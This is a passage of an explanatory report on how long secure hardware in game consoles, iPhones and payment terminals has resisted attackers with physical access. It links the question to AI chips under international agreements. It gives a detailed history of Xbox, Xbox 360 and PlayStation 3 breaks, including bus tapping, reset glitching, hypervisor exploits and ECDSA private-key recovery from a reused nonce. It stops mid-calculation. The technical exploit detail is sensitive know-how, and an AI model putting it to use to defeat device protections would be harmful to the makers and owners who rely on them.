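# How long the secure hardware in game consoles, phones and payment terminals held out

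## What the secure hardware does and how holding time is counted

Secure hardware is the part of a computer chip that protects secret keys and controls which programs the chip may run, even against the wishes of the person holding the device. Game consoles, iPhones and payment terminals all contain it. Companies sell millions of these products, some buyers soon try to break their security, and the results tend to appear at conferences and on hobbyists' websites. Those results are the best public record of how long secure chips withstand attackers who have physical access to the device and unlimited time.

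The secure hardware in these devices has held out for anywhere from days or months to more than twelve years. Michael Steil, who helped lead a group of Xbox 360 hackers, listed times for a dozen devices in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010), including one month for Nintendo's Wii, four months for Microsoft's first Xbox, twelve months for the Xbox 360 and four years for Sony's PlayStation 3. The longest time is for the Xbox One, which went on sale in November 2013 and had its first public, reproducible break in March 2026, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026). How long secure hardware holds out now also matters for AI chips, which a state might hold for ten years under an international agreement while having its own reasons to attack them.

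### What the devices protect, and from whom

Console security has to guard against the console's owner, whereas PC security protects the owner from outsiders. Tony Chen, a security engineer at Microsoft, explained why in a 2019 talk summarised in 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019). An owner can modify a console to play pirated games or cheat online. Makers sell consoles below manufacturing cost and earn the money back on games, so piracy cuts into the profitable part of the business. Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that buying the games would be cheaper.

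With a phone the sides change. Apple describes the purpose of its encryption as protecting the user's data if someone loses the device, a thief takes it or an unauthorised person tries to get in. Here the hardware works for the owner and against whoever has the phone now, and when it fails the owner pays, in exposed messages and photographs. (Phones have a second set of attackers, the owners who want to install software that Apple has not approved. Steil's figures for the iPhone concern them.)

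A shop's payment terminal receives a customer's card details and PIN and must keep both from the shopkeeper, the staff and passing thieves. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) points out that merchants and corrupt employees have free access to the terminal, that customers sometimes hold it long enough to tamper with it, and that fraudsters have posed as service engineers. The merchant buys the terminal from a list that the banks approve, but the cardholder bears the loss. At the time, European banks routinely accused defrauded customers of negligence or even complicity. A shopkeeper choosing between approved terminals therefore lacks the reason a console maker has to spend money on a better chip.

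### One start-up, step by step

Most of the defences operate in the first seconds after someone presses the power button. Copetti's *Xbox 360* describes the whole startup sequence for that console, which Microsoft released in 2005.

The first code the processor runs is the boot ROM, a 32-kilobyte program fixed in the silicon when the chip is made. Neither an attacker nor Microsoft can change it afterwards, so any mistake in it stays in every chip that has left the factory.

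The boot ROM fetches the next program, a small loader, from ordinary flash memory on the circuit board, where anyone with a soldering iron can overwrite it. It therefore copies the loader into memory inside the processor, decrypts it and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the loader changes. It then compares this hash with one that Microsoft has signed using a private key that only Microsoft holds. The boot ROM contains only the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If the hashes differ, the console halts and flashes red lights.

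If they match, the loader runs and checks a second loader, which then checks the core of the operating system (the kernel) and the hypervisor. A start-up sequence in which each program checks the next one's signature before running it is called a chain of trust. Its weakness is that an attacker who controls one program in the chain also controls everything after it, because they can rewrite the code that does the later checks.

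Two further parts of the chip support the chain. The Xbox 360's processor contains 768 fuses, microscopic switches that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Some of them store a key unique to that console, which the factory burns in before shipping and the later loaders need for decryption. This is a root key, a secret fixed in the chip on which its other encryption or signature checks depend. Other fuses count system updates. Each update blows more of them, with room for 80 updates, and at start-up the console compares the count with the software it finds. The counter is there to stop attackers from reinstalling an old version that has a known security hole but still carries a valid Microsoft signature.

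While the Xbox 360 is running, a 128-kilobyte program called the hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and limits what it can do. Only the hypervisor can mark memory as executable, and it does so only after checking Microsoft's signature. An attacker who exploits a bug in a game therefore controls only that game, unless the hypervisor also has a bug.

iPhones start in much the same way. In Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* the boot ROM checks a loader called iBoot, and iBoot checks the kernel. The phone also contains the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards keys and checks passcodes, and this has a verified start-up of its own. Control of the main processor therefore does not automatically bring the keys with it.

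All these designs treat everything outside the processor as suspect. On the Xbox One, that includes every byte read from flash, the hard drive and even working memory (Chen, 2019, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*).

### Glitches, leaks and tampering

A chip needs a steady voltage and clock to carry out instructions correctly. Glitching means disturbing the chip's voltage, clock or reset line for an instant so that it skips or corrupts an instruction. If the chip skips the instruction that halts the console when the fingerprints differ, it runs the attacker's program as if the program had passed the check. This can work even when the code contains no errors. The idea is older than code signing on consoles. Some makers of unlicensed cartridges for the Nintendo Entertainment System of 1985 used a voltage spike to disable its lockout chip, as Prado recounts in *Breaking the console*.

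Timing a glitch is hard because the attacker can't see which instruction the chip is running. A side channel can help. This is information that leaks through power use, radiation or timing while a chip computes. A chip draws slightly different amounts of current for different operations, so a recording of its power use can show roughly how far it has got, and sometimes reveals parts of a key. The attack on the Xbox One used power measurements to time its voltage glitches, over campaigns of about 100,000 to millions of restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Side channels can also reveal a PIN. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022), the card industry's rules for terminals, list sound, electromagnetic emissions and power consumption as possible leaks.

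Against someone who opens the case there are other defences, and Drimer and colleagues sort them by what they do.

Tamper evidence means seals or marks that show an intrusion afterwards. It helps only if somebody inspects the seal and knows what a broken one looks like, and it does not protect a console from its own owner.

Tamper resistance means making intrusion physically difficult, for example with metal barriers or by casting the circuits in a hard opaque compound. Small circuit features also make intrusion harder. Microsoft judged that altering circuits built at 28 nanometres would not be worth the money to an attacker, so it trusted only the processor.

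Tamper response adds sensors that detect an intrusion and a circuit that erases the secrets. The card industry's rules require a terminal to wipe its sensitive data and stop working at once if somebody drills into it, dissolves part of it or splits the casing. Cutting the power to a memory chip can leave the contents readable for seconds or even minutes at extreme temperatures, so some devices overwrite the data as well. Malone (2025) notes in *Just Published* that the current rules make an exception, allowing a key to survive an intrusion if extracting it would destroy the processor that uses it and if the design prevents a stolen key from unlocking earlier traffic.

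### From launch to first public break

Holding time is the time from a device's retail launch to the first public break of a stated kind. If the kind of break isn't stated, the same device can be given different holding times. Steil gave the first iPhone one month in his 2007 table and 11 days in the 2010 version. He gave the Xbox 360 twelve months, although by May 2006, about six months after launch, hobbyists had altered the software in its disc drive to accept copied games. Readers complained about this under his article, and one reply suggested giving the drive its own row. Another reader objected that the table listed a hole in a single application alongside control of an entire operating system. That objection is right, and fixing the end point before counting would address it.

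Three end points cover most of the record. The first is the earliest run of unauthorised code, meaning a program the maker did not approve. This may be a userland break, which gives control of one application, or a kernel break, which gives control of the operating system. The second is boot-level control, which goes deeper, to the start-up code on which everything else depends. The third is the extraction of a root key, which lets an attacker decrypt the maker's software, or in some designs forge it, away from the device. The loss of a maker's private signing key, as happened with the PlayStation 3, belongs under the same heading. That key is never stored in the product, so strictly it is not a root key, but losing it does at least as much damage.

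Altering the disc drive reaches none of these end points, because a copied game is still genuine signed code. Holding time measures the chip's security, and a company can lose a good deal of money to copying while the chip remains secure.

One device can have three holding times because each kind of break faces different obstacles. To run unauthorised code, an attacker needs a usable bug somewhere in a large body of software, much of which handles web pages, saved games and network traffic from outside. Boot-level control requires a flaw in a few kilobytes of start-up code, or a successful glitch. Extracting a root key may require measuring the silicon. On the PlayStation 4, attackers have gained control of the kernel through the web browser and the network software. Prado finds no widely documented public break of the console's hardware root of trust, the boot ROM and keys where the chain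 begins, so the console has a definite holding time for unauthorised code but not yet for the root of trust.

An entry of "not yet" gives only a lower bound on how long a device holds out. Steil listed the PlayStation 3 as "not yet" in 2007, and by 2010 its entry had changed to four years. The Xbox One had lasted almost six years when Chen spoke in 2019, and it eventually lasted more than twice that long.

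Private breaks have the opposite effect, making hardware seem to have held out longer than it did. TechSpot (2026) called the Xbox One attack the first public breach of the console's hardware defences, but outsiders cannot rule out earlier private ones. An intelligence agency or forensic firm with a working attack has good reason to keep it secret. The first break therefore happened no later than the published date, and may have happened years earlier.

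A long holding time can reflect either a good chip or a lack of interest from hackers, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. Nintendo's GameCube had rather weak security and still lasted twelve months, which Steil put down to hackers being busy with the more powerful Xbox. He said the PlayStation 3 lasted four years because Sony let owners install Linux, which was what many hackers wanted from a console, and that the attacks came after Sony withdrew it. The group that broke the console's security in December 2010 also gave the withdrawal as its motive, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. Several of Steil's readers thought this explanation far too kind to the hackers and said the real motive had always been piracy.

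A chip also becomes easier to break as it ages, because attack methods improve every year while the silicon stays the same. In *Attacking smartcards*, a set of lecture slides on the chips in bank cards, Poll warns that ten-year-old cards may be easy to break today.

### One device or a million

How much a break is worth depends on how many devices it affects, which its date doesn't show. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, uses the term "class break" for a vulnerability that breaks an entire class of systems. For hardware, a class break is an attack that, once found, works on every device of a model. A per-device break requires the attacker to repeat most of the work for each device.

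Every first-generation Xbox contained the same secret key, so reading it out of one console exposed them all. Each Xbox 360 has its own key, so a stolen key opens only that console. But unique keys do not protect against a flaw in the boot ROM. The flaw researchers disclosed in Nintendo's Switch in 2018 permanently affects every unit with the original chip.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the research for an attack costs $1 million, and applying it to each device then costs $10 in parts and labour. For N devices, the cost of each is

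$1,000,000 / N + $10.

An attacker who wants one device pays $1,000,010. Spread over a million devices, the research comes to $1 per device and the total to $11 per device. The cost per console drops below Microsoft's $600 threshold at about 1,700 consoles, a tiny fraction of what a popular model sells. If applying the attack cost $700 per console, the total would stay above the threshold however many consoles were attacked. For a mass-market product, the designer therefore gains more from raising the cost of each repetition than from making the original research harder. When a single device holds something worth several million dollars, an attacker can afford the $1 million of research even if the result works on no other device.

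Real attacks often fall in between. The Xbox One attack is a class break because it works on the 2013 model in general, but according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026), it takes multiple hardware modifications and is very difficult to carry out.

Certifiers score developing an attack separately from repeating it. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a European scoring method, awards points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires. The identification score covers creating the attack and showing once that it succeeds, and the exploitation score covers carrying it out again. The card industry's 2022 rules make the same split. Extracting the keys that protect PINs must score at least 35 points, with at least 15 from exploitation, so a terminal would fail if its keys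 were easy to extract once someone had worked out how.

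## The first Xbox and the Xbox 360, 2001 to 2012

Microsoft built the first Xbox in a hurry, largely from PC parts: an Intel Pentium III processor, an ordinary hard disk and a pair of support chips from Nvidia. It went on sale in America on 15 November 2001, according to Copetti's *Xbox Architecture*. The boot ROM had to sit inside a larger chip, because an owner could swap a separate one. The processor was the best place, since the code would then never leave it, but a custom processor would have cost far more than Intel's standard one. So Microsoft settled for the southbridge, the support chip that connects slower parts such as the disk and the flash memory, as Steil (2005) explains in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*. Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, a group that wanted to use the console as a cheap computer.

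### The key that crossed the circuit board

The boot ROM was only 512 bytes long. It set up the memory, decrypted a loader held in flash memory, checked that the decryption had worked and started the loader, which then did the same for the kernel. It also contained the 128-bit secret key for the decryption, the console's root key. But the processor could run this code only by fetching it from the southbridge, so the code and key crossed the circuit board unencrypted every time the console started. Microsoft relied on the speed of that connection to protect them. A former employee confirmed to Steil's group that the developers had thought nobody could listen in.

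Andrew Huang, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined the Xbox's flash memory. His memo is the main source for what followed (Huang, *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, 2002). At the top of the memory he found what looked like the start-up code, but its decryption routine produced only noise. When he overwrote that part of the flash, the console started as usual, so the real code had to be somewhere else. Huang took the false code for a clever decoy. According to Steil, the build tools had attached an outdated version of the boot ROM by accident, and nobody had looked at the result. If they had attached the current version, Microsoft would have shipped its secret key in readable form in every console.

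Huang decided against opening the southbridge because he would have needed a facility that strips chips layer by layer and an electron microscope. Tapping the main memory would have meant monitoring 128 data lines at once. The connection between the southbridge and the northbridge had only ten signals. Commercial equipment for analysing such a connection cost more than $25,000, so he designed a small circuit board to tap it and recorded the traffic with a programmable chip left over from his thesis work. The job took three weeks of spare time, and each board cost about $50. The recording did not show which bytes were the key, so he tried each 16-byte stretch in turn until the decrypted output stopped looking random.

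The memo is dated 26 May 2002, and on 3 June Reuters' *MIT Grad Student Hacks Into Xbox Security System* (2002) reported that the documents had come out over the weekend. That puts the public loss of the root key about six and a half months after launch. The four months in Steil's later table must refer to an earlier event. The $50 figure somewhat understates what the attack required. Steil points out that Huang had MIT's hardware laboratory and years of relevant training, and that no analyser an ordinary person could afford would have kept up with the connection. Later attackers did not need the laboratory, however, because every console held the same key.

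### A check that could not detect changes

Knowing the key would have mattered less if the boot ROM had properly checked the loader. It used the cipher RC4, which turns the key into a long string of random-looking bytes, the keystream. RC4 combines each byte of the program with the matching byte of the keystream by exclusive-or (written ⊕), an operation that cancels itself when applied twice:

encrypted program = program ⊕ keystream

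After decrypting the loader, the boot ROM compared its last four bytes with a fixed value. The loader was encrypted with RC4, in which a changed byte affects only itself, so an attacker could rewrite the middle of the loader without altering the last four bytes. The outdated code in the flash used RC5, in which a change also garbles the bytes that follow, so the comparison would fail. Steil concluded that Microsoft had replaced RC5 with RC4 without noticing that the check depended on this difference.

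Companies soon sold modchips, small add-on circuits that replaced or altered the contents of the flash. Early ones needed 31 soldered wires, later ones needed nine, and some needed no soldering.

Attackers also found a way in that did not require the key. When the check failed, the boot ROM was supposed to switch itself off and run past the last address in memory, which halts an AMD processor. Early development machines had AMD processors, but Microsoft switched to Intel and apparently never repeated the test. Intel processors continue at address zero instead, a behavior that dates from the 1970s, so a hacker known as visor got in by placing an instruction there.

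Microsoft responded with a revised console, version 1.1. The company scrapped thousands of finished southbridge chips, changed the key and added a hash of the loader. The Xbox Linux Project extracted the new boot ROM's code within two weeks of the consoles appearing. PC processors still carried a feature for compatibility with 1980s software, and the group used it to start the processor from flash memory instead of the boot ROM. A small program in flash could then copy out the secret code.

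The new hash was no more secure. Microsoft had so little room left in the 512 bytes that it converted a very small cipher, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm, into a hash function. Flipping two particular bits of a 32-bit word together leaves the output unchanged, which made it possible to redirect a jump instruction in the loader without changing the loader's hash. A standard textbook warned against using the algorithm this way. Visor's method still worked too, and Microsoft decided that scrapping the chips a second time would cost too much.

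Hackers could also break into the first Xbox through software. Games ran with the same privileges as the kernel, so a modified saved game could take over the whole machine. The Linux group used this to alter the console's start menu, which had a flaw in how it read fonts. Microsoft corrected the menu and blocked the old version, but the hackers then found the same flaw in a second program that Microsoft had signed, and later in a third. Blocking the third would have broken games that used the online service.

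Steil sorts the 17 mistakes into design, implementation and policy, and calls the security system "a complete failure". Many of the mistakes came from attempts to save money. For example, Microsoft bought memory chips of uneven quality, and the long set-up routines they needed left no space for a proper check. His evidence for this is good, but some of his advice is easier to dispute. He argues that anything that only makes an attack harder is wasted effort. That is close to true when one successful attack can serve millions of buyers, but a designer who needs a chip to last a certain number of years may find a delay well worth having. He also says Microsoft should have negotiated with the hackers and allowed them to run Linux, which is what his own group wanted.

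### What Microsoft changed for the Xbox 360

At the end of his memo, Huang had recommended trusting no connection on the circuit board and replacing the shared secret with a public-key signature. The Xbox 360, launched in America on 22 November 2005, did both. Intel had refused to share its processor designs with Microsoft, but IBM agreed to, so Microsoft could put the boot ROM, the fuses and an encryption unit inside the processor. Tapping the board no longer revealed anything that would let an attacker forge a loader.

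Huang had also foreseen that an attacker could let the console check a genuine program and then alter the copy in working memory. The Xbox 360 defended against this with hardware that encrypted data on its way to the memory chips and decrypted it on the way back, using keys that changed each time the console started. For the most sensitive areas, including the hypervisor, the processor also kept a hash of each block inside the chip and stopped the console if a block no longer matched its hash. Encryption prevents an attacker from reading the memory or writing anything meaningful into it, and the hash detects any change. The kernel's code was encrypted but not hashed, and ordinary data was neither, because the graphics chip and other parts had to read it.

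Games on the Xbox 360 no longer had full control of the machine because they ran under a hypervisor, whose code was short enough for a few people to read in full. The console also had fuses that counted updates.

### The hypervisor flaw of 2006

The first break used an error that Microsoft introduced almost a year after launch, in a system version released on 31 October 2006. By 16 November, the person who found it had unsigned code running with the hypervisor's privileges. A public demonstration followed on 30 December, thirteen months after launch. These dates come from a pseudonymous advisory (Anonymous Hacker, *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, 2007). Steil's table lists twelve months, which fits the November date.

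Programs request services from the hypervisor by number. The hypervisor checks that the number is within the permitted range, then uses a table to find where the code for that service begins. The number was 64 bits long, and the lookup used all 64, but the check read only the lower 32. If the services were numbered from 0 to 96 in decimal and the check read only the last two digits, a request for service 500,012 would pass as number 12. The hypervisor would then go to entry 500,012, far outside the table.

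On the Xbox 360 this was worse than an ordinary stray lookup, because the upper part of an address also determined whether the encryption and hashing applied. An attacker could place a false table entry in unprotected memory and choose the upper half of the number so that the lookup read that entry. The hypervisor then jumped to the address in the entry.

An attacker needed a console running one of two system versions and a way to place data in ordinary memory, which the advisory assumes the attacker has. The advisory gives no success rate, and the method did not depend on luck. An update could close the hole completely. Microsoft received the details on 3 January 2007 and released a corrected version on 9 January, and the technical explanation was withheld from the advisory until the end of February. Microsoft's public statement, reproduced in HITB's *Hackers crack Xbox 360 security* (2007),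 said that the issue could only help a user with physical access to the console, although such users are the attackers a console has to resist.

Hackers still thought well of the console's design. Huang wrote on his blog, in *xbox 360 hypervisor privilege escalation vulnerability*, that its architects had solved a very difficult problem "almost flawlessly". The dates partly support him. Earlier system versions did not contain the error, but someone exploited it within sixteen days of its appearance. The twelve months therefore measure how long Microsoft went without making an exploitable mistake in the hypervisor, and give little indication of how long such a mistake would go unexploited.

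### Back to the flawed version through a debug port

The fuses were meant to stop owners from going back to the flawed version. In 2009 hackers found a way around them, usually called the JTAG hack after the type of test port it used. *Modern Game Console Exploitation*, a set of course slides by DeBusschere and McCambridge (2012), still listed the fuses as the feature that prevented downgrading.

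The attack started from a small controller in the southbridge that Microsoft had left outside the chain of trust. The controller manages the power button, the fans and similar functions. Its program sits in the same flash memory as the loaders, and the console never checks a signature on it, according to Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*. As Prado explains, the attacker writes a new image to the flash with an old loader, the old flawed kernel and a modified program for the controller. A debug port remains usable for a short time during start-up, and the modified controller uses it to trigger the flaw. Every loader and kernel in the image carries a genuine Microsoft signature, and the protection against going back to old versions was too weak to reject them.

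The attack required only a soldering iron and a device for rewriting the flash chip. None of these accounts gives a success rate. An update closed this route as well. Later loaders contain the fingerprints of the two flawed versions and will not start them, according to Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, a page by the discoverers of the next attack. The update did not affect consoles that owners had already modified and kept off Microsoft's servers. The flaw had come back more than two years after Microsoft corrected it because nobody could withdraw the signatures that allowed it.

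### The reset glitch

By 2011 the current version of the hypervisor had no known flaws, and the console rejected older versions that did. Two hackers, GliGli and Tiros, then attacked the processor with electrical glitches. According to Free60, the console hacker tmbinc had already said that the Xbox 360 was not designed to withstand glitching.

A processor's reset line is used to restart it, but GliGli found that a short enough pulse on this line instead disturbs whatever instruction the processor is carrying out. The attackers slowed the processor down, so that the right moment lasted longer, and then sent the pulse while a loader was comparing the hash of the next program with the stored one. The hashes appeared to match, and the console ran a program it should have rejected. Positive Labs later found that the pulse corrupts a neighbouring instruction rather than the comparing instruction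 itself. The neighbouring instruction copies a result from one place to another, and the pulse changes the value to zero, which in this code means that the hashes match.

On average, one attempt in four worked. The attackers also altered the small controller's program so that the console restarted itself until an attempt succeeded. This took four attempts on average, with about a 6 percent chance (0.75¹⁰) of ten failures in a row. Older models usually started within thirty seconds, while others could take a few minutes. The pulse came from a cheap board with a programmable logic chip, which the owner soldered into the console.

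Newer models had a further obstacle, since a key unique to each console encrypted the loader that the attackers wanted to replace. They got past it with the same property of RC4 that had ruined the check in the first Xbox. The hackers had readable copies of the equivalent loader from older consoles and guessed that the first few bytes were identical. Combining those bytes with the encrypted ones gave them that stretch of the keystream:

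keystream = encrypted program ⊕ program

With it they could encrypt a few instructions of their own without knowing the key. The glitch made the console accept these instructions, which then read out the key.

Microsoft had been able to correct the hypervisor in six days because the error was in a program that it could rewrite, sign and send out. The glitch defeated a correctly written comparison by disturbing the silicon, and no download could change how the silicon responded. Microsoft could in principle have written a loader that was harder to glitch, but on the newer models the boot ROM would still have accepted the existing one. That loader did not check the fuses that mark old software as withdrawn, so an attacker could always put it back, which is why Free60 called the attack unpatchable. In *Implementing Electrical Glitching Attacks*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Giller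 (2015) more cautiously described it as generally not patchable.

The caution was justified, because an update did make the attack worse for its users. It gave older consoles the two-part loader of the newer ones, and the original, more reliable variant works only on system versions from before that change, according to ConsoleMods' *Xbox 360:RGH*. For almost six years, Positive Labs recalls, modders had to use a slow and unreliable method that could take several minutes to start a console. The silicon stayed the same, but hobbyists then found better ways to slow the processor, which made the attack more dependable and, on some models, start-up nearly instant. After 2021 one of them moved the whole attack into the console's own small controller, which made it cheaper because it needed a few soldered connections but no added chip.

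Only new hardware stopped reset glitching. Microsoft changed the last revisions of the Xbox 360 and designed the Xbox One in response to these breaks, and reset glitching was not possible on the Xbox One (*Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*).

The reset glitch was a class break for the millions of consoles already sold, but each one took a little work, because its owner had to open it and solder, or pay someone to do it. The glitch gave boot-level control more than five years after the console's launch.

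### Bad Update, 2025

The glitch did not exploit a flaw in the hypervisor's own code. After the January 2007 fix, nobody published another software flaw in the hypervisor for eighteen years. Free60 remarked that newer versions apparently had none. Ryan Miceli considered it one of the most secure pieces of code Microsoft had ever written, and had found nothing significant when he searched it for flaws. About fifteen years after that search, in February 2025, he released an exploit that broke it without any added hardware. He describes the work in *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* on icode4.coffee.

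The exploit, called Bad Update, begins with a modified saved game for *Tony Hawk's American Wasteland*, which gives kernel-level control. To get from there to the hypervisor, Miceli targeted memory that is encrypted but not hashed. Kernel code can overwrite this memory, but anything written without the key decrypts to garbage.

The encryption depends on the address, a key that lasts until the next restart, and an extra value that changes whenever the console reuses a block of memory. That value is only 10 bits long, so it has 1,024 possibilities. Microsoft had provided a function that lets games store encrypted data. Miceli used it to have the console encrypt data of his choice at the right address, and saved the result. He then kept making the console reuse the block until the same extra value came up, when the saved data would decrypt correctly. In a first test on ordinary kernel code,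 this took between thirty seconds and a minute.

He still needed to find data in that memory that the hypervisor would act on. He went through about 85 old system updates and extracted about 25 small signed programs that the hypervisor runs on request. One of them unpacks a compressed loader and keeps its working data, including the address for the unpacked data, in memory without a hash. Memory with a hash comes in 64-kilobyte slots, and the program's two 32-kilobyte buffers filled one, leaving no room for the working data. Slightly smaller buffers would have left room for it, and this attack would have failed.

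Miceli's code then had to replace the stored address with a false one while the hypervisor was still unpacking the data. If it did so in time, the hypervisor wrote the unpacked loader over part of itself. He could not choose what the hypervisor wrote, but the last block happened to contain two instructions that together store one byte at any address. With those he could change the hypervisor as he liked and switch off the signature checks.

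The first version of Bad Update succeeded about 35 percent of the time and took up to half an hour. The owner has to run it again every time the console is switched on, and Miceli himself recommended the reset glitch to anyone who wanted a modified console for everyday use. Dubey (2025) reports in *Xbox 360 jailbreak gets easier with Bad Update 1.2* that by August 2025 version 1.2 had raised the success rate to 80 percent, and that two recorded runs took 33 and 44 seconds. Bad Update needs a USB stick and, in one variant, the free trial of a music game. It works even on the late Winchester models, which have improved security, according to Time Extension's *You Can Now Hack Any Xbox 360 With Just A USB Thumb* (2025).

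Microsoft could presumably close this hole with an update, as it closed an earlier one in 2007, but a maker may stop issuing fixes long before its devices stop working. Miceli reported the hole, yet the newest system version on 1 October 2025 still dated from November 2019, and the exploit works on it (Free60's *Bad Update Hack*).

The hypervisor's eighteen years without a published flaw are weaker evidence of its strength than they seem. The weakness had been in the console since 2019 at the latest, and probably much longer, but most people who wanted to run their own programs had been able to do so by other means since 2009 or 2011, so they had little reason to look for it. When Miceli looked again, with seven years of professional experience he had lacked the first time, he needed two and a half months. The earlier breaks also helped him, because he worked on an already modified console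 that let him see inside the hypervisor as it ran. The hypervisor was still not a poor piece of work, since few people could have done what Miceli did.

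## PlayStation 3, 2006 to 2012

Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux from the console's launch in November 2006, whereas Xbox 360 owners had to break into their consoles to run their own programs. For more than three years, nobody published a break of the PlayStation 3. Then, between January 2010 and January 2011, hackers took control of its hypervisor, operating system and start-up sequence, and published a private key that Sony used to sign its software. The group behind the deepest of these breaks said that Linux had kept hackers away until Sony removed it. If so, how long a device holds out depends on what its maker allows owners to do as well as on its chip.

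### A core that locks itself

The console uses the Cell, an IBM processor with one main core and several smaller ones, each with 256 kilobytes of its own memory. A smaller core can run a program in isolation. The hardware loads the program into the core's memory, decrypts and checks it, and closes that memory to the rest of the chip. The main core can exchange data with the isolated core only through a small shared area. According to *Cell Broadband Engine Security Architecture*, data in the isolated core stays safe even if an attacker controls the operating system or the hypervisor. *Cell Broadband Engine™ processor security architecture and digital content protection* explains that the chip can also repeat its checks while the console is running, because many attacks alter software after start-up.

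Sony ran its decryption and signature checks in isolated cores. At start-up, programs in those cores unlocked the hypervisor and then the operating system for the main core. Linux could replace Sony's operating system, but the hypervisor still ran beneath it and blocked its access to the graphics chip and other parts.

### Hotz's memory glitch, January 2010

George Hotz, a 20-year-old already known for unlocking the iPhone, announced in January 2010 that he had control of the PS3's hypervisor. Slashdot's *PS3 Hacked?* quotes his count of how long the console had held out, "3 years, 2 months, 11 days". He said in The Register's *Once impenetrable PS3 cracked wide open* (2010) that the work had taken him five weeks and that software alone had not been enough.

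Hotz started from Linux, whose kernel can ask the hypervisor for a block of memory and later give it back. When the kernel gives it back, the hypervisor deletes the entry that lets the kernel use the block. Hotz disturbed the connection to the memory chips at that moment, so the deletion failed. The hypervisor now treated the block as free, but the kernel could still write to it. He then had the hypervisor create a new table of memory permissions. If it placed the table in that block, he could edit the table and give himself access to the hypervisor's own memory.

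The attack took about 15 minutes and often failed. Lawson (2010) pointed out in *How the Playstation 3 Hypervisor Was Hacked* that it did not reach the isolated core or the root keys. Playing copied games would have required further work. Sony nevertheless responded by announcing on 28 March that a system update on 1 April would remove the Linux option because of "security concerns" (PlayStation Blog, *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update*, 2010). Owners who refused the update would lose online play and any new games that required it. The redesigned PlayStation 3 Slim, on sale since September 2009, had never offered Linux.

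### The USB dongle, August 2010

The first break that ordinary owners could use was PSJailbreak, a commercial USB stick that imitated a hub with several devices connecting and disconnecting. The console reads a USB device's description twice, first to learn its length and then in full. One of the imitation devices reported a different length the second time. The mismatch made the operating system write past the end of a block of memory, overwriting data that determined which code ran next.

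This gave the hackers control of the kernel only. The hypervisor and the isolated core remained intact but did not prevent piracy. The hackers altered the operating system to run games from the hard disk, and the hypervisor marked any memory as executable without checking a signature, which the Xbox 360's hypervisor would not have done. In *Console Hacking 2010*, a later talk that showed how to defeat the console's security, Bushing, Sven and colleagues (2010) said that breaking a fifth of the security had given pirates everything Sony wanted to deny them.

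Sony closed the hole with an update, and hackers looked for a way to reinstall the older version. The console had no fuses to count updates, according to course slides from the University of Arizona. It had a service mode for Sony's repair centres, which a USB device could unlock by proving that it held a secret key. The console used the same key to check the proof, so hackers who already controlled the kernel could copy it. They could then use a leaked Sony repair program to reinstall old software without any check of how old it was.

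Sony also went to court, and in late August 2010 an Australian judge temporarily barred four retailers from importing or selling the dongle. The court traced the supplier to a Chinese company through a bank account in Hong Kong, according to The Register's *Judge extends Oz PS3 mod dongle ban* (2010). The day before the judge extended the ban in September, someone released free software for a similar attack (HITB, *Aussie court upholds ban on PSJailbreak dongle*, 2010).

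### The fail0verflow talk, December 2010

Bushing, Sven and their colleagues belonged to fail0verflow, a group that had broken the security of Nintendo's Wii. They presented their results on 29 December 2010 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Berlin.

With control of the operating system, the group could already make the isolated core decrypt Sony's programs, because the core decrypted any genuine file without checking where the request came from. To get the keys themselves, the group exploited a bug in a program that ran in the core. This program copied in a list of software that Sony had withdrawn. The list included its own length, and the program copied that much data without checking that it would fit. An overlong list overwrote the program's code, which let the group run its own code in the core and read out the core's decryption keys.

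Sony's own program accepted the attacker's data, so nobody needed to break the hardware. PSDevWiki's *Boot Order*, a hobbyists' reference page, still lists the Cell's hardware check of isolated programs as unexploited.

Sony could not simply withdraw the faulty program, because at start-up the console read its software from flash memory twice, first to run it and then to verify it. An attacker who controlled the flash could supply an old version to run and the current one to verify.

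### How two signatures reveal the private key

The keys from the isolated core could decrypt programs but not sign them. A member of fail0verflow told the BBC that Sony kept its private signing key in a vault at headquarters (*iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key*).

Sony used a standard method called ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm. The signer first reduces a program to a number z, its hash, and chooses a secret number k, which must be new and unpredictable for every signature. A calculation on the elliptic curve turns k into another number, r. This is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. If d is the private key and n is a large public prime, the signer then calculates

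s = (z + r·d) / k, modulo n.

"Modulo n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n. The signature consists of r and s. Someone with the program and its signature knows z, r and s, but has only one equation for two unknowns, k and d. Each additional signature adds an equation, but its new k adds another unknown, so collecting signatures doesn't help.

Sony's signing software used the same k every time. The same k also produces the same r, so two signatures give

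s1·k = z1 + r·d
s2·k = z2 + r·d

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes d:

(s1 − s2)·k = z1 − z2

k = (z1 − z2) / (s1 − s2)

The first equation then gives the private key:

d = (s1·k − z1) / r

All of this arithmetic is modulo n, so dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse, the number whose product with it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n.

A toy example shows the steps. It is the algebra alone, with no real curve behind it, and a real n has dozens of digits. Take n = 101 and r = 45. The first program has z1 = 10 and s1 = 82, and the second has z2 = 30 and s2 = 17. Then

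k = (10 − 30) / (82 − 17) = −20 / 65.

Modulo 101, −20 is the same as 81. The inverse of 65 is 14, because 65 × 14 = 910, which is 9 × 101 + 1. So k = 81 × 14 = 1,134, which leaves a remainder of 23. Next,

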